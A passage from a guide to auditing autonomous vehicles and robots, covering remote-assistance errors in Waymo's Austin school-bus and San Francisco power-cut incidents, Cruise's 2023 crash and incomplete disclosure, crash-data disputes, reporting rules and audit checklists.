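An auditor could easily have used the cabin recordings to find out what operators did. If operators used their phones on one trip in ten, an auditor who watched recordings of 50 randomly chosen trips would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of seeing no phone use.

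Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would fix this detection failure, but a distracted operator would still be a poor safeguard against others.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

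According to the NTSB's preliminary account, three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, including the Waymo, and there was no crash. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this account in March.

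The five other drivers don't excuse the Waymo, which had stopped correctly and would probably have stayed put if the assistant had answered "Yes".

The NTSB has not said what the assistant saw. An auditor would need the exact picture and would need to know its size on the screen, when the camera took it, and whether it was a still or live video. A still can capture a flashing light while it is off. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the question of whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, since the bus was standing still and Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres. But a picture taken before the stop arms came out could have misled the assistant.

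The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A clearer question would be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?", with "can't tell" as a third answer that keeps the car stationary. An auditor can test this by showing the same recorded scenes to two groups of assistants, one for each wording, and comparing their errors.

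### Whether the machine may overrule an answer

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their machines would ignore dangerous advice, but the office thinks the Austin event casts doubt on this. The claim may still be true of some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the assistant is answering a factual question that the car could not answer confidently itself, the car has much less to check the answer against.

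Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to refuse unsafe path suggestions and verifies in every software release cycle that they do. An auditor should ask whether those tests include wrong answers to factual questions.

How much weight an answer deserves depends on how sure the machine was beforehand. Suppose a car is 95% sure that a bus has active signals, and assistants give the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the assistant says "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

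(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99)

or about 16%. Driving on would be reckless at those odds, even though the assistant is right 99% of the time. If the car had been only 50% sure, the chance would be 1%. A sensible design would therefore ask a second assistant, or simply wait, whenever an answer contradicts strong evidence from the car's own sensors. The calculation assumes that the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the car's. If glare on one camera confuses both, the answer deserves less weight.

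### How many machines one assistant can serve

Suppose one assistant serves 40 machines. Each machine asks for help twice in four hours, and each answer takes two minutes. That makes 80 requests and 160 minutes of work, so on average the assistant is busy for 40 minutes of every hour and has 20 to spare.

But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to answer, the average wait before the assistant starts on a request is

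W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

where s is the time per answer and ρ is the share of the assistant's time that is taken up. With ρ at two-thirds, the average wait is two minutes. If the company adds 15 machines without adding staff, ρ rises to 92% and the average wait to 11 minutes. A fleet only 38% larger makes machines wait more than five times as long.

The worst case is an event that triggers requests from all the machines at once. With 40 machines, the last one waits 80 minutes for an answer. The average workload doesn't predict this delay because the requests have a common cause, like two sensors that fail together in fog.

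### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

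Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were out by noon, but requests didn't far exceed their usual volume until about 5 pm. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

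Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, close to the 40 in the example. If all 829 cars had requested help once at the same moment, and all 70 assistants had been free to spend two minutes on each, the last car would have waited 24 minutes. Waymo says most exchanges take only seconds, which would shorten the wait. But a car might request help again at the next dark signal, and the same assistants were serving other cities, so the wait could also have been longer.

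Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. An earlier suspension would have helped but would not have cleared the streets at once. Reports to the city about robotaxis peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A plan for stopping a fleet therefore has to cover where the cars go and who moves the stuck ones.

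Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that a region has lost power, and its product director told a city hearing that they then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. To judge whether removing the check is safe, an auditor needs to know how often assistants stopped cars from making mistakes at dark signals.

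### Drills with emergency services

The power cut also overwhelmed the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters arriving at the substation had to move another car.

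Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the same line five times while the city's emergency centre was active. The calls lasted 38 minutes in total and got no effective response. The city says the mayor had to text Waymo before the company dealt with the problem. An auditor who asked for the year's longest hotline calls would have found this event before December.

The city's records probably leave out many other incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA admits that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to make companies test them with the city, both on the road and in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined disaster.

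A tabletop exercise can show that nobody has the authority to suspend service, but an on-road drill is needed to test whether a firefighter can move the car. When a robotaxi blocks their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and may then have to drive the car themselves. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency responders, but that figure doesn't show whether the procedure works. Police in Austin have complained that the cars often ignore hand signals, according to AI Directory. The drill should include a firefighter who has never had the training, since one may well arrive first.

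Companies can't train bystanders. A child may run up to a delivery robot, and a shopper may step over a barrier to film a humanoid. Passengers are only slightly easier to prepare. Waymo tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them use their own judgement about getting out. The auditor should watch what the public does around the machine on an ordinary day, and treat any safeguard that depends on people reading a sign as weak.

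### Shifts and training

In their letters to Markey, the companies describe how they manage fatigue. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

| Company | Typical working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
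| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Nine-hour shifts in its examples, including one from 9 pm to 6 am | Lunch not specified; assistants can log out when tired |

These are the companies' own statements, so an auditor should compare them with time sheets. Hours alone are also a poor guide to errors, because someone who answers a question every few minutes may stay more alert through a long shift than someone who watches a screen where nothing happens. Plotting wrong answers against the hour of the shift and the time of day is more useful.

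Waymo measures its assistants on accuracy and speed. A time target can encourage guessing, particularly when a queue builds, so the auditor should check whether accuracy falls on busy days. Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That removes someone who may be giving bad answers, but it could discourage assistants from admitting errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

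Waymo requires all assistants to recertify every six months. In November, Waymo (2025) announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had completed an independent audit of its remote assistance programme. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that the programme followed an industry code of best practice. The power cut came a month later and the Austin event the month after that. One wrong answer doesn't discredit an audit, because no training can prevent every mistake. The backlog raises more doubt, because Waymo's summary of the audit mentions training, daily operations and cybersecurity, but not a test of what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once.

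### Maintenance and isolation from power

Maintenance workers often have to work within a robot's reach. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. Of these deaths, 83% involved robots fixed in place, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, in many cases during maintenance. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents that injured operators in robot-related work from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. These figures aren't rates per robot or per hour, and they mostly describe factory arms, so they can't show whether mobile robots are safer.

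Experience and training don't remove the danger. In 1984 an industrial robot trapped a die-casting operator against a steel safety bar and killed him. He had 15 years of die-casting experience and had attended a week of robotics training three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*.

The standard protection is to isolate the machine from every source of energy, a procedure called lockout. The worker stops the machine, disconnects its power, and fits a personal padlock so that nobody else can reconnect it. The worker then releases any stored energy and tries to start the machine to confirm that it has no power. The emergency stop is not a substitute, because a colleague can reset it and some parts may still have power.

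Lockout is harder on mobile robots because they carry their own batteries, and fleet software may send a robot on its next job while someone is cleaning its wheels. Switching off the power can also release stored energy. If the warehouse robot's lift is holding a 400-kilogram crate half a metre up, the crate has about 2,000 joules of energy, roughly three times that of the loaded robot at top speed. A worker has to lower or support the crate before cutting power to the lift. A humanoid also needs support, since it may fall on the person repairing it.

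Some jobs, such as calibrating a moving arm, can only be done with the power on. The usual precautions are a low speed limit and a hand-held switch that lets the robot move only while the worker holds it in a middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. The auditor should ask for a list of jobs done with the power on and question whether each one needs it, since workers may leave it on just to save time.

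### Does a human in the loop add safety?

Companies often present human involvement as an extra layer of protection, and sometimes it is. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. People can also understand situations that developers didn't anticipate, such as a police officer's improvised diversion.

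The Tempe operator added little safety because her job was to watch for something that almost never happened. Remote assistants have an easier job in one respect, because they get a specific question and don't have to stay alert for hours waiting for a hazard. But an assistant may rely too much on the car to refuse a bad answer, while the car's designers rely too much on the assistant to give a good one.

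Whether assistants help overall depends on how good the machine has become. Suppose cars send 10,000 requests a month and would choose wrongly 300 times if they decided alone. Assistants correct 90% of these errors, leaving 30, but they also give a wrong answer in 1% of the other 9,700 cases, adding 97. The total is 127 errors, less than half the 300 the cars would have made alone.

Now suppose better software cuts the cars' own errors to 50. Assistants who are just as good as before leave five of these uncorrected but introduce about 100 new ones. The cars now make about 105 errors with help, compared with 50 without it. Some errors are much worse than others, so the company should do this calculation separately for each type of question. It may find that assistants should keep answering questions about school buses but stop answering those about parked vans.

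The public can't do this calculation for any of the seven companies, because all of them refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. An auditor should insist on seeing how many errors the assistants corrected and how many correct decisions they turned into errors. Without those figures, the auditor shouldn't count human checks as a safeguard.

### Audit items for human procedures

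A live test of remote staff needs spare assistants on duty so that it doesn't delay real requests. During a maintenance check, everyone needs to be out of the machine's reach before anyone tries to start it.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people follow the written procedures on ordinary days? | The procedures; records that reveal shortcuts, such as dropped items and shutdowns | Compare the counts; watch a night shift and a busy shift without notice | A routine shortcut that managers accept or don't know about |
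| Does the on-site operator stay attentive? | Recordings of operators; a record of who reviewed them and what followed | Watch a random sample; stage a harmless hazard on a closed site | The operator misses the hazard, or nobody reviews the recordings |
| Can remote assistants answer correctly from what they see? | The exact pictures, questions and answer options; errors corrected and errors introduced, by type of question | Slip recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue | Errors above the stated limit, or no way to answer "can't tell" |
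| Is the machine safe when an answer is wrong? | Every command that remote staff can send; the rules for rejecting an answer | Give false answers to factual questions and unsafe route suggestions on a closed course | The machine acts on an answer that its own sensors strongly contradict |
| Can the remote team handle a surge? | The longest waits of the past year; the staffing calculation; the written threshold for suspending service | Simulate a simultaneous request from every machine in one area | Machines wait in dangerous places beyond the stated limit, or nobody on duty may suspend service |
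| Can emergency crews stop or move the machine quickly? | The longest hotline calls; reports from joint drills and the repairs that followed | Call the hotline without notice; ask an untrained firefighter to move the machine | A response slower than the stated limit, or a procedure that works only for trained crews |
| Can the machine move while a maintenance worker is within reach? | The isolation steps for each energy source; a list of jobs done with the power on | Watch a worker isolate the machine, then send start commands from the controls and the fleet software | Any movement, stored energy left in place, or a powered job without a good reason |

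## Incident logs and what they must allow an investigator to reconstruct

After an accident, an investigator has to find out whether a sensor, the software, a monitor or a person failed. Most of the evidence comes from records the company kept, and people use the word "log" for three different kinds of record.

| Record | Warehouse example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
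| Technical recording, made by the machine | Laser distances, world estimate and motor commands before the robot hit the raised forks | What the machine measured, estimated and did | Anything its sensors didn't cover |
| Register of incidents and near misses, kept by the organisation | "Robot 14 hit forklift, crate damaged, no injury", with the cause and the repair | Problems that keep coming back, and whether anyone fixed them | Events that nobody noticed or reported |
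| Report to an authority, written by the company | A form sent after a robot injured a worker | What the company told the authority, and when | Events below the reporting threshold, and details the company left out |

The technical recording is usually the most detailed, but it can accurately record a wrong estimate, as it did in the forklift collision. An investigator therefore also needs the raw sensor data. For anything the sensors didn't cover, the investigator needs an outside source, such as another robot's recording or fresh scratches on the forks.

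### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned, a legal review by Quinn Emanuel and a technical review by Exponent. Exponent measured time from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

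| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

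Just before the impact, the car's lidars could detect only her raised leg. The collision software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

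Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so a log of fault codes would have explained very little. The left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not track them. Investigators could establish this because the recording included both the camera images and the software's output.

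*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) judges the car more harshly than Exponent does. Exponent thought that the first impact might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own calculation, braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided it. The two claims are compatible, because she landed at that same moment and the software would have had no time to react. Koopman's stronger point is that, in the seconds before, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The two agree about the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on.

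### How Cruise lost track of what its staff knew

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds. Cruise didn't interview them until 10 and 12 October. According to the interview notes, one could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car pulling over. When Quinn Emanuel tried to speak to the two assistants after mass layoffs in December, one declined and the other didn't reply.

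Meanwhile, the incident team in San Francisco classed the crash as minor. The car had sent a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. Someone told him to bring his phone to Cruise's premises instead of uploading the files to the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy.

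The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system didn't alert staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. An engineer had already worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45. Photos were in the incident database by 2:23, but the database recorded only who opened it, not which files they viewed. Lawyers reviewing the incident therefore couldn't establish who had seen the evidence of dragging.

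Koopman recommends a scripted handover from remote staff to the incident team, with each message logged at the time. He also found no mention of a methodical procedure for preserving the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs. An auditor can ask for the handover script and the preservation procedure before any crash.

### How incomplete disclosure cost Cruise its permit

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to rely on the full video to show officials what had happened, but internet problems probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Forensic reviewers couldn't determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars.

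Federal rules required Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, which was due within a day, and stated in its ten-day report that there were no updates. A paralegal had prepared both reports with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

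Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Its conclusion looks weaker after Cruise's later admission, which the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in a press release titled *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets set conditions. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise corrected four earlier crash reports that had also lacked necessary details.

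### What a recording has to contain

Or proposes a standard record for each action a machine's model puts forward. The record has seven parts, shown here for the warehouse robot's collision with the forks.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor observations | Laser distances, with a gap where the beam passed under the forks |
| World estimate | Aisle free |
| Proposed action | Drive ahead at 1.5 m/s |
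| Limits in force | Top speed, permitted zones, minimum clearance |
| Evidence for the estimate | Scanner working; map two days old |
| Monitor's decision | Allowed, with a code for the reason |
| Fallback | None ordered |

These entries would point an investigator to the scanner rather than the planner or the monitor. If the log omitted the proposed action and the monitor's decision, the investigator could not tell whether a robot braked late because of a slow planner or a slow monitor.

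The record must also include what the machine did, measured from wheel speeds and brake pressure, because a motor may not carry out its command. It must include the version of every model, map and setting, including those from suppliers. Practitioners who checked the audit requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues added only one, which concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies. If a cloud service helped choose the route, the record should include its response, since the service may have changed before the investigation.

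The log should also cover the people involved. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes auditability as the ability to reconstruct actions and decisions and assign them to the people or components responsible. For a robotaxi, that means storing each question sent to a remote assistant, the picture the assistant saw, the answer, and the time of each.

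All these entries need a common clock. In the Cruise crash, the car ordered braking 0.53 seconds after the pedestrian landed. If the camera's clock had been half a second ahead or behind, that delay could have appeared to be almost zero or about twice as long. An ordinary quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, so the machine has to synchronise its clocks often and record each correction.

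### What starts a recording

Storing everything a robot records is expensive. Suppose a robot has four cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second. Together they fill 9 gigabytes an hour, and 200 such robots working 16 hours a day would produce about 29 terabytes a day. A common solution is to continuously overwrite old data and keep a stretch only when an event triggers a save.

A trigger that depends on the machine detecting a collision will miss any collision the machine doesn't detect. Useful additional triggers are hard braking, a monitor's intervention, a lost connection and a button for staff. The company should also save some stretches of operation at random, because only these can reveal a danger that set off no trigger.

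The saved recording has to be long enough to cover the whole incident. A fixed window of a few seconds before and after an impact would have lost part of the Cruise incident, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. A better rule is to keep recording until the machine has been still for a set time and nobody is touching it.

### Protection from alteration and loss

A tamper-evident log reveals changes but can't prevent them. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint. To guard against this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, and the auditor can check that the log still matches the fingerprints sent earlier. This method can't detect events that the machine never recorded or readings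 that were already wrong when it recorded them.

Companies are likely to lose more evidence through routine deletion than through deliberate tampering. A near miss may seem trivial until the same robot injures someone months later, when the records of the first event may already be gone. The operator therefore needs a way to freeze records immediately, including those held by suppliers, and a named person who can order this at any hour.

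### The data dispute in Benavides v. Tesla

Even a complete recording is of little use to outsiders if only the manufacturer can find and decode it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The driver was using the Autopilot driver-assistance system and had been reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

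Angulo and the Benavides family sued in federal court in Miami. According to their lawyers, the car sent crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then located the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla denied intending to conceal it, and one of its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy.

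Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame for the crash, since he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the damages was about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

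The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing data affected its decision. Whoever was right, an auditor should find out where each copy of a recording goes, what deletes the copy on the machine, and who outside the company can read it. The auditor should also request a recording by the route that a police officer or an injured person would have to use, and time the reply.

### Near misses and misleading counts

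A register is most useful when it includes near misses, because they are more common than injuries and can reveal the same hazard earlier. Staff need a definition of a near miss that they can apply without arguing, such as "the robot came within 30 centimetres of a person while moving", because different shifts would interpret "unsafe behaviour" differently.

As with Waymo's school-bus violations, an incident count is of little use without a record of how much the machines operated. Suppose one warehouse has 12 near misses in 6,000 robot-hours and another has five in 1,000. The first has more near misses but a lower rate, at two per 1,000 hours compared with five. NHTSA apparently took account of this in its settlement with Cruise, which required the company to report its vehicle miles travelled, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure*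 (2024).

Rates can mislead too, because they depend on how many events people report. An auditor can estimate the missing ones by comparing two sources. If staff reported *a* near misses, a review of ceiling-camera footage found *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly

N = ab / m

If staff report 20 events, cameras record 30, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 12, or about 50, so staff reported 40% of them. This formula assumes that staff are equally likely to report an event whether or not a camera recorded it. Dramatic events probably tend to appear in both, in which case the true total is higher.

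Now suppose managers make reporting easier. The next year the true number of events falls to 40 and staff report 80% of them. The register grows from 20 entries to 32, although the warehouse has become safer. A manager whose bonus depends on a shorter register would have a reason to make reporting harder again. The auditor should check the reporting share and the severity of the events before treating a rise as bad news, and should be suspicious of a busy site with an empty register.

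### Reporting duties in the United States and the EU

American companies that test or run automated vehicles must report a crash to NHTSA under its Standing General Order if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline from one day, which had applied to Cruise, to five. The order doesn't cover warehouse robots, but American employers have to report serious injuries to workers whatever the cause. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems.

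| Rule | Event | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Serious crashes, including those with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
| NHTSA's order | Other automated-vehicle crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage | Monthly report |
| US workplace rules | A worker's death | 8 hours |
| US workplace rules | A worker's admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
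| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

None of these rules generally requires a company to report near misses. When a Waymo car passed a school bus without hitting anyone, the order did not require a report because there was no crash. An operator that records only reportable events in its register is therefore ignoring most of its warnings.

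Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, so a robot's log could comply and still be too sparse to reconstruct a collision. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, but in the Benavides case more than six years passed between the crash and the verdict.

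Until a provider has informed the authorities, the Act also forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to repair the rest of its fleet quickly should first preserve a working copy of the old software. These duties take effect with the Act's other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. Most robots that count as machinery will be subject to such duties through the Machinery Regulation instead.

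### Privacy and legal exposure

A robot that records everything also records workers' faces, patients in hospital beds and the insides of people's homes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists data minimisation, collecting no more data than a purpose requires, among the principles that carry over to physical machines largely unchanged. It is difficult to apply to incident logs because nobody knows in advance which part of a recording an investigator will need.

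Blurring faces helps protect privacy, but it can destroy evidence. Exponent used video to judge that the pedestrian in San Francisco had not looked towards the Nissan, and heavy blurring could have hidden this. A better compromise is to delete ordinary footage within days, keep the original of any triggered recording under restricted access, and give most staff a blurred copy. The system should log each viewing of each file. Keeping evidence off the normal channel to protect privacy, as apparently happened with the Cruise photos, leaves the people who need it uninformed.

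Anything in a log can become evidence against a company, so lawyers may also advise it to record less. But recordings can also clear a company. Cruise's video proved that the Nissan had struck the pedestrian first, which early news reports had left out. Federal agencies penalized Cruise for what it left out of its reports, not for the collision. A company that fears lawsuits can reasonably limit speculation about blame in its register, but it should not limit the measurements.

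### The timed reconstruction test

The most direct test of a logging system is to choose a past event at random and have the operator reconstruct it within a set time. The company's register may omit some events, so the auditor should also draw from other sources, such as repair invoices, first-aid records, customer complaints and public incident databases.

The operator then has, for example, four hours to produce a timeline with the raw sensor data, the software versions, the proposed and executed actions, the monitor's decisions and any messages from remote staff. The auditor should choose the hour and have whoever is on duty do the work, rather than the one engineer who knows the system. Cruise's full video was not ready until four hours and 45 minutes after the crash, partly because the police had to release the car before anyone could unload its data. Staff received an alert more than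 four hours after that, a delay that a drill could have exposed.

As with regression tests, one successful reconstruction is weak evidence. If a company can't reconstruct 10% of its events, an auditor has to test 29 events chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

A detailed timeline produced quickly can still be wrong, so the auditor should also stage a harmless event, such as a robot nudging a foam block, and film it with a separate camera. The operator reconstructs the event without seeing the film, and the auditor compares the reconstruction with the film.

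### Audit items for incident logs

The auditor should work on copies of real recordings and agree beforehand who may see footage of identifiable people.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the staff on duty reconstruct a past event within the set time? | Past reconstructions, with the time each took | Choose events at random, some from outside the register; stage one and film it separately | A missed deadline, or a timeline that contradicts the outside footage |
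| Does the recording contain everything an investigator needs, in the right order? | A list of recorded data, including software versions and remote messages; clock corrections | Wire a lamp to the emergency stop, press it in view of the cameras, and compare the recorded times | Estimates without raw data, no record of the monitor's decisions, or clocks that disagree by more than the stated limit |
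| Does every serious event start a recording that lasts long enough? | The triggers, the length saved and the share of random samples | Stage a near miss, a collision the sensors can't detect, and a long event | No recording of an event that should trigger one, or a recording that ends before the machine is at rest |
| Would anyone notice if a record changed or disappeared? | Fingerprints held by an outside party; deletion rules; a log of who viewed each file | Alter one entry and delete another in a test copy; order a freeze on a set of records | The change goes unnoticed, or routine deletion continues after the freeze |
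| Can an injured person or an investigator obtain and read the recording? | The location of every copy; past requests and replies | Send a request by the public route and open the files without the company's help | No reply within the stated time, missing data, or files that only the manufacturer can read |
| Does the register include most near misses? | The definition; reports and hours of use for each site; repairs that followed | Compare a week of reports with camera footage and automatic records of hard braking | A reporting share below the stated minimum, or a repeated hazard with no repair |
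| Do reports to authorities match what the company knew? | Reports with their drafts, approvals and dates; the matching recordings | Compare a sample with the full recordings and the notes of remote and on-site staff | A report that leaves out a material fact, or one that nobody corrected after new evidence arrived |

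## Testing a checklist against real incidents

The 35 audit items for sensing, updates, monitors, human procedures and incident logs need testing because a safety document can look sensible and still be inadequate, as the paperwork at Buncefield was. Incident replay is a first test that takes little effort. It checks whether the list would have exposed the conditions behind a past incident, using only what an auditor could have known beforehand.

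*Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* describes a similar test in medicine. The researchers searched a national database for every orthopaedic operation in 2008 filed as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Of the 316 records they found, 133 met their criteria for inclusion, and they rated from 1 to 5 how preventable each of these cases would have been with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The choice of cases can therefore affect the result as much as the ratings do.

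### How to run a replay

1. Freeze the checklist and choose the incidents by a fixed rule, such as "every event in one named database in 2026 in which a legged robot touched a member of the public". If reviewers pick cases one by one, they will tend to pick those the checklist handles well.

2. List the conditions behind each incident, using the investigation report if there is one. A condition has to exist before the incident. "Nobody reviewed the cabin recordings" is a condition, whereas "a pedestrian crossed the road" is an event that no audit could have found.

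3. Restore what an auditor could have known the day before. This means setting aside every later document and asking whether the evidence existed then and whether an auditor would have had access to it.

4. Have two people judge separately whether an item would have exposed each condition. They have to name the item, the check and the result that would have counted as failure. "A good auditor would have noticed" doesn't count, because the credit then belongs to the auditor.

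5. Count the hits, the misses, the disagreements and the conditions with too few facts to judge, and publish all four numbers.

Suppose a replay covers 40 conditions. Both judges call 22 of them hits and 8 misses, disagree on 6, and have too few facts to judge the other 4. Of the 36 conditions they could judge, the checklist caught between 61% and 78%, depending on how the 6 disagreements are resolved. Settling the disagreements informally and reporting only the higher figure would hide how much the result depends on interpretation.

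The table applies the method to five incidents from earlier sections, with one condition for each.

| Incident | Condition | What an auditor could have known | Item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
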